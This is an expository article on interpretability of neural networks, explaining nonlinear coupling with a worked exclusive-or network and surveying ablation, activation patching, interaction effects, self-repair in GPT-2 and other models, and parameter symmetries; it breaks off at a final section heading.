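# Interpretability of learned systems with many nonlinearly coupled parameters

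## What a coupled nonlinear system is and what it means to inspect one

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models get from their inputs to their outputs. The hardest models to interpret are neural networks, which underlie current language and image systems. A neural network consists of a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. A training procedure sets the parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The recipe is ordinary arithmetic, so anyone with the parameters and a big enough computer can carry it out, but usually nobody can say what a particular parameter is for.

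Two properties of that arithmetic cause much of the difficulty in interpreting it. It is nonlinear because at many points it cuts off a running total or passes it through a curve, so doubling an input need not double the output. Its parameters are also coupled, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of others. Both properties appear in a network small enough to work out on paper.

### A network with nine parameters

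A two-layer network turns a list of input numbers x into an output y in two steps:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

y = u · h + c

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, a unit that multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the results and its bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Here that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers, h, are the neurons' activations. The second step multiplies the activations by the weights u, sums the results and adds a last bias c. W, b, u and c are the parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

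The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives a network of this kind that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. It has two neurons in the middle. Both give each input a weight of 1, but the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1. The output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. When both inputs are 1, the first neuron computes 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network correctly outputs 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

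| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (ReLU of −1) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the output weight of −2 to −1 raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 1. The other three outputs stay the same because the second neuron is at zero for those inputs. If the second neuron's bias were −2 instead of −1, the neuron would also be at zero for (1, 1), and the same change would have no effect. The effect of the output weight therefore depends on a bias one layer earlier, which is about the smallest example of nonlinear coupling.

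A linear model does not have this problem. It computes y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, so raising x₁ by one always changes y by w₁, whatever the other inputs and coefficients are. Without ReLU, the network above would also be linear. Its output would be 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is wrong for (0, 0). Jurafsky and Martin show that any stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. With ReLU, x₁ has no single effect on the output. When the inputs are not negative, the output rises one for one with x₁ as long as x₁ + x₂ is less than 1, and falls one for one beyond that.

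Even in a linear model, where a coefficient shows exactly how the model uses an input, it can mislead us about the world. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) gives the example of a flu risk model whose coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

### How training sets the numbers

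Somebody chose the nine parameters above by hand, each for a known purpose, whereas training sets parameters without anyone assigning them a purpose. It starts from small random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter alone moved slightly. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass using the chain rule. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many times. If the loss is ½(y − t)², where t is the right answer, the gradient entry for the weight from x₁ to the second neuron is (y − t) × u₂ × x₁ when that neuron is active, and zero when it is not. This entry depends on the output weight u₂, which changes in the same step. Each parameter's final value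 therefore depends on the values the others had during training.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's line that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their training history is mostly inaccessible too. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) points out that the final parameter values can depend on the order in which the network saw the training data, which makes even a two-parameter network hard to explain by its training.

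### Access, tracing and prediction

Inspecting a network can mean access, tracing or prediction. Access means being able to see every parameter, and every activation for any chosen input. Tracing means following the calculation for one input from start to finish, as in the table above. Prediction is the most demanding, because it requires a description much shorter than the network that still gives its behaviour correctly on new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this last sense. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling the network more precisely.

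The little exclusive-or network passes on every count. Its short description is "count the ones, and take off two if both inputs are on".

Lipton's older terms help show where larger models fail. A model is simulatable if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", which in practice means taking the input and the parameters and working through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A model can have one property without the other. A linear model with 100,000 meaningful inputs is decomposable, but nobody could simulate it. A nine-parameter network straight out of training, with weights like 0.83 and −1.27, takes a minute to simulate but may have no part that makes sense by itself. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a deep enough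 tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Philosophers had found a similar difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X". Opacity is therefore relative to an agent, and it can end if it is not essential. Humphreys uses an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature.

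Humphreys leaves open which elements count as "relevant", saying that this depends on the kind of process. If the relevant elements of a large network are its individual multiplications, the network is essentially opaque to every human, and no research will change that. If they are a smaller set of regularities in those multiplications, as temperature is a regularity in the motion of molecules, the network is opaque only until someone finds them. Most interpretability researchers work in the hope that the second case holds.

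### Open weights

Many developers publish their models' parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such models open-weight and gives Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples. It distinguishes them from open-source models, whose training code and data are also public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has complete access to it and can use a computer to trace any input through it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that researchers get the full output probabilities and all internal states, which is enough for many interpretability questions, but not for those about the role of the training data.

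The download does not include an account of what the parameters do. The network's makers have no such account either, so an outsider with the file starts where they did when trying to predict the network's behavior. Open weights do let outsiders run the experiments that might produce such an account. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have every weight and every elementary operation, but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those.

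Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that a short description must exist. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to state how good a position in the board game Go is, although networks estimate it well. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that much of what a capable network stores is detail about a complicated world (that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns carry them), and that kind of detail does not compress. This is a persuasive argument against summarising an entire network on one page, but a weaker one against summarising single behaviours. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights held at zero, and in one of them found a handful of connections that close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This rule fits in a sentence and covers strings the model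 has never processed.

Researchers also disagree about which property of networks makes them opaque. Søgaard holds that it is size, and that nonlinearity by itself makes nothing opaque. One example chains two ReLU-like steps. If x is above 30, f is 3x + 4, and otherwise f is x; then if f is above 15, g is 4f + 3, and otherwise g is x. A patient reader can work out that g equals x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Søgaard adds that a linear model with millions of terms would also be opaque to people, because they could not keep the terms in mind.

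Both points are right, but nonlinearity still matters a great deal in large networks. A linear model with a million coefficients has a million constant effects, which are tedious to list but remain separate. A layer of n ReLU neurons with at least n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the inputs have a different set of effects on the output within each combination. Thirty neurons are enough for about a billion combinations. Size makes a network hard to understand in Søgaard's sense, and nonlinear coupling determines how quickly that difficulty grows with size.

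### The basic tools

Because reading the parameters does not explain what a network does, researchers experiment on it instead. The most common experiment is ablation, in which the researcher sets some part of the network to zero, or to its average value, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes, and checks how the output changes. Zeroing the second neuron in the exclusive-or network changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 but does not change the outputs for the other inputs. OpenAI found that its quotation-mark connections still did the task with the rest of the model removed, and that the model failed without them. A variant, activation patching, replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different input. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the second input mentions the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. Tests on one part at a time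 can miss effects that two parts have only jointly, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for several types of connection.

Attribution gives each input, or each internal part, a share of the responsibility for one output. This share is usually computed as how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. For images, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. Lipton warns that such a map is only local and may look very different after a change to one pixel. Attribution in the exclusive-or network is also local, since x₁ gets a share of +1 at (0.5, 0.2) and −1 at (1, 1).

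In probing, researchers train a simple classifier on a network's activations, without changing the network, to test whether the activations carry information about some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so the network may not use the information a probe finds.

A counterfactual test changes one aspect of the input, holds the rest fixed and records how the output changes. Swapping the applicant's name on a loan application is a simple case. The test needs no access to the parameters, so it also works on closed models.

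A recent experiment shows how far ablation can get towards prediction for single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took four small transformers (the network design behind language models), two of them sparse, with about 98 or 99 per cent of their weights at zero, and two dense. They zeroed one nonzero weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions shifted most, and had a language model write a short rule for what those places had in common. Then they tested the rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₋ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and Lᵣ the loss with the weight on only where the rule holds, then

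recovery = 1 − (Lᵣ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule covers every place where the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to reach at least 0.75, and switching the weight on everywhere *except* where the rule applied had to recover no more than 0.25. The rule could also cover at most half of the text, which excluded rules that were merely broad.

In one sparse model, 37 per cent of the sampled weights passed on the text the language model had used to write the rules, compared with 12 per cent in Pythia-70m, a dense model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten fresh slices of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably. The rates fell to 15 per cent for that sparse model and 0.4 per cent for Pythia. A second sparse model had a rate of 9.6 per cent, against 1.5 per cent for its dense counterpart. Most of the rules that passed in Pythia had fitted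 the original text but failed on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute the difficulty with dense models to superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Part of the gap may also arise because none of the weights sampled from Pythia had a large effect when zeroed alone, which left little for any rule to capture. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, and does not explain what the weight does on those occasions.

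## Why the effects of parts do not add up

Ablation measures the effect of removing one part of a network while every other part stays in place. With nonlinear coupling, that effect can depend on what happens to the other parts, so the effects of ablating parts one at a time usually do not add up to the effect of ablating them together. The difference, called the interaction, is sometimes larger than the effect under study.

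### Two parts

Let f be some measure of a network's output, such as its score for the right answer. Write f(1,1) for its value with two chosen parts present, f(1,0) with the second ablated, f(0,1) with the first ablated, and f(0,0) with both ablated. The interaction between the two parts is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two parts equals the effect of the first when the second is present, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus its effect when the second is absent, f(1,0) − f(0,0). When the two effects match, the interaction is zero and the effects of the parts add.

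Suppose a system's output depends on two parts, and we measure each part's effect by ablating it alone. If the output is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise, each ablation removes the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 2, even though removing both parts lowers the output by only 1. If either part is enough to produce the output, ablating one changes nothing, so the separate effects add up to 0, even though removing both still lowers the output by 1.

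| | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The result also depends on what counts as a part. Take the exclusive-or network of the previous section with both inputs at 1, where the output is 0. If the parts are the two inputs, setting either one to 0 gives 1 and setting both to 0 gives 0, so the interaction is −2. If the parts are the two neurons, ablating the second gives 2, ablating the first gives −2 and ablating both gives 0. The interaction is zero because the last step of the network only adds the neurons' contributions. If the parts are two parameters, the second neuron's bias and its output weight, zeroing the bias gives −2, zeroing the weight gives 2 and zeroing both gives 2, so the interaction is +2. A claim that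 a network has few interactions therefore means little unless it specifies whether they are among inputs, neurons or parameters.

### More than two parts

With three parts, the interaction between the first two may itself change when the third goes missing. The size of that change is the third-order interaction. For a set S of any size the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over every subset T of S

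where f(T) is the output with only the parts in T present and |S| is the number of parts in S.

Ablating parts singly and in pairs can miss interactions among three or more parts. If any one of three parts is enough to produce a behavior, ablating one or two of them doesn't change that behavior. A researcher who tested every single part and every pair in the intact network could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three contributes to it.

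Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impossible. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is still the standard test case in this field, has 144 attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another). These form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In the worst case, no search method avoids this growth, as the next section explains.

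*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the total interaction between a chosen set of parts and each remaining part, without measuring every interaction separately. The method removes the set and records how much the effect of each remaining part changes. The paper proves that this change is exactly the sum of the interactions, of every order, that link the remaining part to the removed set. The computation required grows only with the number of remaining parts tested. But researchers must already know which set to remove, and the method gives only the total, not the contribution of each order.

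### What Shapley values hide

Many attribution methods give every part a single score, and the best-known scores of this sort are Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who wanted a fair way to divide a team's winnings. Put the parts into the network one at a time, note how much the output rises when each arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. This is the same as splitting each interaction equally among its members:

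score of part i = Σ I(S) / |S|, summed over every set S that contains i

The scores always add up to the output, apart from whatever the network gives with no parts present. But they don't show how the network would respond to losing one part. When a network needs both of its two parts to output 1, a part raises the output by 1 if it is added second and by 0 if it is added first, so it scores ½ on average. When either part suffices, the order is reversed and each part again scores ½. Two parts that each add half also score ½. The scores are therefore the same whether losing one part would make the network fail completely, leave its output unchanged or halve it.

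Averaging works less well for exclusive-or. When both inputs are 1, whichever is set first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input scores zero, even though flipping either one changes the output.

Other attribution methods have the same limitation. *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that fourteen of them amount to different rules for allocating interaction effects among parts. Each rule gives one number per part, and these numbers cannot show that two parts depend on each other.

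### Tests for a sum of parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon asked when a complex system can be understood piece by piece. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its components are much stronger than those between them. His example is an insulated building divided into rooms, with thin partitions dividing the rooms into cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a room's temperature over a day, one needs the average temperature of the other rooms but can ignore differences between their cubicles. Simon suspected that complex systems without this kind of structure might largely escape human understanding.

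The test for a neural network would be to sort its parts into groups, measure the interactions within and between groups, and check whether the interactions between groups are small.

In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1997) sets a stricter standard, with four conditions that a property must meet before the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Mass meets all four, but the nine-parameter exclusive-or network fails each one for at least some choice of parts.

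| Condition | What happens in the exclusive-or network |
|---|---|
| Swapping parts makes no difference | Exchanging the output weights 1 and −2 turns the answer for (0, 1) from 1 into −2 |
| Adding or removing parts changes the amount, not the kind | Without the second neuron the network counts ones instead of computing exclusive-or |
| Regrouping the parts makes no difference | With both inputs at 1, zeroing the second neuron's bias and its output weight separately shifts the output by −2 and +2, which cancel; zeroing them together shifts it by +2 |
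| Parts neither help nor hinder one another | The same bias and weight have an interaction of +2 |

Whether a system meets these conditions is a matter of degree and can depend on how the system is divided into parts. Wimsatt later warned that people easily mistake a system for the sum of its parts when they use approximations or carry a result over from one decomposition to another, and that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. This warning applies well to neural networks, because designers choose how many heads and layers a model has, but training does not necessarily give each one a single job.

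In a transformer, each layer adds its contribution to a running total for every word, called the residual stream, and later layers read that total. The contributions come from attention heads and from an MLP, a small network of the two-layer kind described earlier. At the end, the model rescales the total and converts it into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next word. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows in full that the logits are a sum of the layers' contributions if the rescaling factor stays fixed. This sum is exact for the contributions as they stand, but each contribution depends on the ones before it. If someone removes one and later ones change in response, the original sum no longer shows how the removal affects the logits.

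Layers may not be good candidates for Simon's rooms, because in many language models neighbouring layers partly oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly in agreement. Doubling one layer's contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition and reducing it weakened the opposition, roughly in a straight line. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on. It does not appear in GPT-2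 or Microsoft's Phi models.

This result only partly supports near-decomposability. Most of the opposition is local, which fits Simon's account, and McGrath and colleagues likewise found that ablating one attention layer changed only a few later ones. But if each layer partly undoes the one before, grouping layers into pairs separates as many interacting neighbors as it keeps together. Single layers are therefore poor units for decomposing the system, and nothing in the data suggests better boundaries.

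### Interactions inside GPT-2

The best-studied behaviour in GPT-2 small is identifying the indirect object of a sentence. If a prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure success by how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". In 2022 they traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

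Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked in this model for the three pairwise cases in the table, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They sorted the connections into types, then removed one or two connections leading into the same component, thirty times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did almost nothing. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The AND gates tended to join connections with different jobs, and the OR gates joined connections with the same job, as one would expect of backups.

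Adders contributed the most to the output, so much of this behaviour is additive. It is unclear how common each type is, because the proportions depended on the search method. One method found the three types in nearly equal numbers, while another found mostly adders.

A much larger interaction appears when the whole circuit counts as one part and the other 118 heads as another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated heads by activation patching, replacing their activations with those from a similar sentence in which no name repeats. Ablating the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and ablating everything outside it lowered the margin by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is about +2.5, which is larger than the separate effect of the outside heads. Those heads help when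 the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name when it is not. This circuit is as good a candidate as any group of heads in a language model for one of Simon's rooms, but it is far from independent of the heads outside it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived what makes an interaction large. They consider one component and everything that bypasses it on the way to the output. If changing the input moves the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B, then

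interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

where H is the average curvature of the later computation, meaning how fast its slopes change. With no curvature there is no interaction, however big the changes. With curvature, the interaction grows with both changes.

Researchers can check for interactions by spoiling one head in a normal run, then restoring that head in a spoiled run. Without interactions, the two experiments give the same number. For one head in layer 9, restoring it raised the margin by 2.58, but spoiling it lowered the margin by only 0.29. The head ranks first of 144 by restoring and twelfth by spoiling. When the two inputs differ only in one singular or plural word, the two rankings agree almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996). For the Mary-and-John task with no repeated name, the correlation is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A study that uses nearly identical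 inputs may find additive parts because its inputs differ too little for the curvature to have much effect.

Some benchmarks for interpretability methods use transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that translates programs into network weights, so the right explanation is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interactions in 99 of 129 such programs. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without handling the interactions that make trained models hard to explain.

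### Self-repair

Self-repair is the clearest case in trained models of either of two parts being enough on its own. When a researcher ablates one part, later parts change in a way that makes up for some of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared an attention layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and the rest of the network responds. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. At the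 same time, late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the lost direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response.

The Chinchilla model repaired itself when parts were removed, even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Researchers had earlier guessed that models learn self-repair from dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined the effect more systematically. They concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single mechanism, and they traced part of it to the final rescaling step.

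Gong and colleagues describe the effect in terms of interactions between attention heads. In GPT-2 small, three heads contribute most to writing "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups lowers the margin 1.9 times as much as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal activations, the margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond, so the backups' response makes up for part of the loss.

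They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component in every measurement that tests one part at a time on the intact network. Their method, which compares effects before and after the removal, ranked the known backups far above most other heads. On other behaviours, its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so it is not yet a reliable way to find new backups.

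Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing does. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons they turned their signal down by degrees. On their scale λ is +1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is fully reversed. The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line:

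E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ opposes the core neurons even in normal runs. Weakening the core also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair from the outside. The slope is much like the pairwise interaction, since both measure how much one part's effect depends on another's signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

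Full deletion tests only one dose, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a steady counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues also tested intermediate doses, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of others reasonably well, which is consistent with a counterweight. So is the fact that neighbouring layers oppose each other in ordinary runs. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights pointed to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of a model. The relationship also stops being linear once the dose goes past full reversal.

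The idea of a dose may also help explain a disagreement about the GPT-2 backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight, all among the four that most resemble the main heads, had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. Other backups did respond to the ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with ones from another sentence, whereas Gong and colleagues zeroed them. The two procedures may not remove the same amount of signal, so whether a head counts as a backup may depend partly on how the experimenter ablates the main heads.

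The newest measurements suggest that repair also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the Mary-and-John task on six Pythia models, which share the same training data and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models at equal damage, the removal of heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model made up for all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above where it started. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained as damage.

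Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the difference to attention heads that lower the leading answer's logit. In the 410-million-parameter model, these heads subtract about 1.1 logits in a normal run, a quarter of the margin, and they subtract less when the answer weakens. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they subtract only 0.2 logits, so a reduction in their effect can restore little. The other attention heads also respond less in the larger models.

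This does not contradict the 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues measured in a 7-billion-parameter model, because they ablated whole layers and tested recall of facts. But it does make applying results from small models to large ones risky. Ablation seems to understate the importance of parts most severely in small models, which researchers study most.

### Interactions among inputs

The same formula applies to the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, except that researchers mask inputs instead of ablating them. To mask an input, they replace it with a neutral value such as its average. Liu and colleagues give the example of three image patches that together show a mouth. The patches interact if the network's score gets a boost that disappears when any one of them is masked.

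An input with n variables has 2ⁿ subsets, each of which could have its own interaction. Liu and colleagues report that in networks trained on images, text, tables and 3D shapes, only a small number of subsets have an effect well above zero, and these nearly reproduce the output. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the number of such subsets grows as n^κ, with κ between 0.9 and 1.2 in practice. Doubling the number of variables then roughly doubles the number of interactions that matter, while squaring the number of possible ones.

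Liu and colleagues offer a reason for this. Suppose noise of typical size σ disturbs each input, and masking shifts an input by a distance τ. In the simplest case the variance of an interaction among k inputs is proportional to

(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1

If the noise is half the size of the masking step, this is 0.56 for two inputs and 8.3 for ten. Training has trouble learning interactions among many inputs because their signals are so erratic. Zhang and colleagues found that networks do learn them once training runs so long that the network starts to overfit, improving on its training examples but no longer on new ones. At that stage, complex interactions appear on a few examples, and their positive and negative effects largely cancel.

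The evidence for a short list of interactions is weaker than it looks. The interactions add up to the output by algebra, even in a network with random weights, so only the shortness of the list is evidence about trained networks. The length of the list depends on choices the researchers make. Liu and colleagues group pixels into patches because the calculation over single pixels would take far too much computation, and Zhang and colleagues describe a fitting step that searches for the shortest list it can find. Both papers have the same corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so the finding would be more secure if unrelated groups reproduced it.

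Liu and colleagues caution that these interactions are not human concepts. A person recognises a large ball as easily as a small one, but the large ball is harder for the network because checking that it is all one colour requires an interaction among many more pixels.

Even a reliable short list of interactions would describe only the network's input-output behavior. Every network that computes exclusive-or has an interaction of −2 between its inputs when both are 1, regardless of its size, so this value cannot be used to identify which neurons or parameters produce it.

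## Why many parameter settings and many explanations fit the same behaviour

A network's behaviour does not determine its parameters, because some changes to the parameters leave every output unchanged and many more leave the outputs nearly unchanged. The parameters do not determine a single explanation either, because researchers can find several sets of parts in a single trained network that each reproduce the same behaviour. This limits what researchers can conclude from one weight or circuit.

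### Exact symmetries

If the two neurons in the exclusive-or network from the first section swap places, each keeping its own incoming weights, bias and output weight, the outputs stay the same. The last step only adds up the neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways. Four neurons have 24 orderings, and the number for the 3,072 neurons in a single MLP of GPT-2 small has more than 9,000 digits.

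We can also rescale a ReLU neuron without changing the network's output. For any positive number a, ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z), so we can multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a and divide its output weight by a. The second neuron of the exclusive-or network has incoming weights of 1 and 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of −2. Doubling the first three and halving the last gives 2, 2, −2 and −1. When both inputs are 1, the neuron now computes 2 instead of 1, but it still contributes −2 to the output.

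The size of a single weight therefore means little. Changing that output weight from −2 to −1 broke the network in the first section, but −1 is the correct value once the incoming weights and bias have doubled. Only the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight stays the same, at −2 in both versions. Rankings of weights by gradient change too, because the output weight's gradient doubles along with the neuron's activation. Training often penalises large weights, which favours one scale over the others, but that scale reflects the penalty and not the function.

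Attention heads have even more freedom. A head uses two tables of weights, called query and key, to determine which words it attends to, and only their product matters. In GPT-2 small the two tables meet in 64 dimensions, so multiplying one by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and compensating in the other leaves the product unchanged. The two tables that control what the head copies have the same freedom. Over 144 heads, the parameters can move in about 1.2 million independent directions without changing the model's behaviour.

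Zeroing a neuron has the same effect in every reordered or rescaled copy of a network, so ablation results apply to all of them. The symmetries only rule out explanations that depend on a neuron's position in its layer or on the size of a single weight, so they don't make the network unintelligible.

More parameter settings work if the network only has to be right on a fixed list of inputs. If we change the second exclusive-or neuron's bias to −1.5 and its output weight to −4, the network still gets all four rows of the table right, so tests using only zeros and ones can't distinguish it from the original. But for the inputs 0.5 and 0.7, the original network outputs 0.8 and the new one outputs 1.2.

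### Directions that hardly matter

Most of the freedom in a trained network is approximate. If δ is a small change to the parameters at a minimum of the loss, the loss rises by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the table of second derivatives, or curvatures. H splits into independent directions, each a particular combination of parameters with its own curvature. Physicists call a model *sloppy* when these curvatures range over many powers of ten. A few combinations then fix almost everything the model predicts, and the rest can drift a long way unnoticed.

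A model with two parameters shows how this happens. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two decaying parts,

y(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)

and both rates are 1. Raising both to 1.1 lowers y at time 1 by 0.070. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 changes y by only 0.004. Measurements of y therefore fix the sum of the rates far better than either rate alone, and a fitted model can predict well with both rates noticeably wrong. In a sloppy network, likewise, a weight's trained value may be largely an accident of where training started, and any meaning belongs to the combinations that have high curvature.

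Curvature does not capture all of this freedom. If the two rates differ from 1 by +d and −d, the squared error grows as d⁴, so its curvature at d = 0 is exactly zero although d does have an effect. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, handles such cases by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly as

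V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A parameter w contributes ½ to λ if the loss grows as w², ¼ if it grows as w⁴, and nothing if the loss ignores it. The two decay rates together have λ = ¾, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters has λ = 1. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost the same thing.

For large networks, researchers estimate λ by letting the parameters wander at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss:

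λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

Here n is the number of training examples and β, usually 1/log n, sets the strength of the pull. The result is a single number that measures how much freedom the parameters have, without showing which weights have it. It also depends on the loss, which is an average over many inputs, so a direction can look almost flat because it affects only rare inputs. Someone inspecting a network for unusual behaviour may care most about those inputs.

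### Rival circuits in one network

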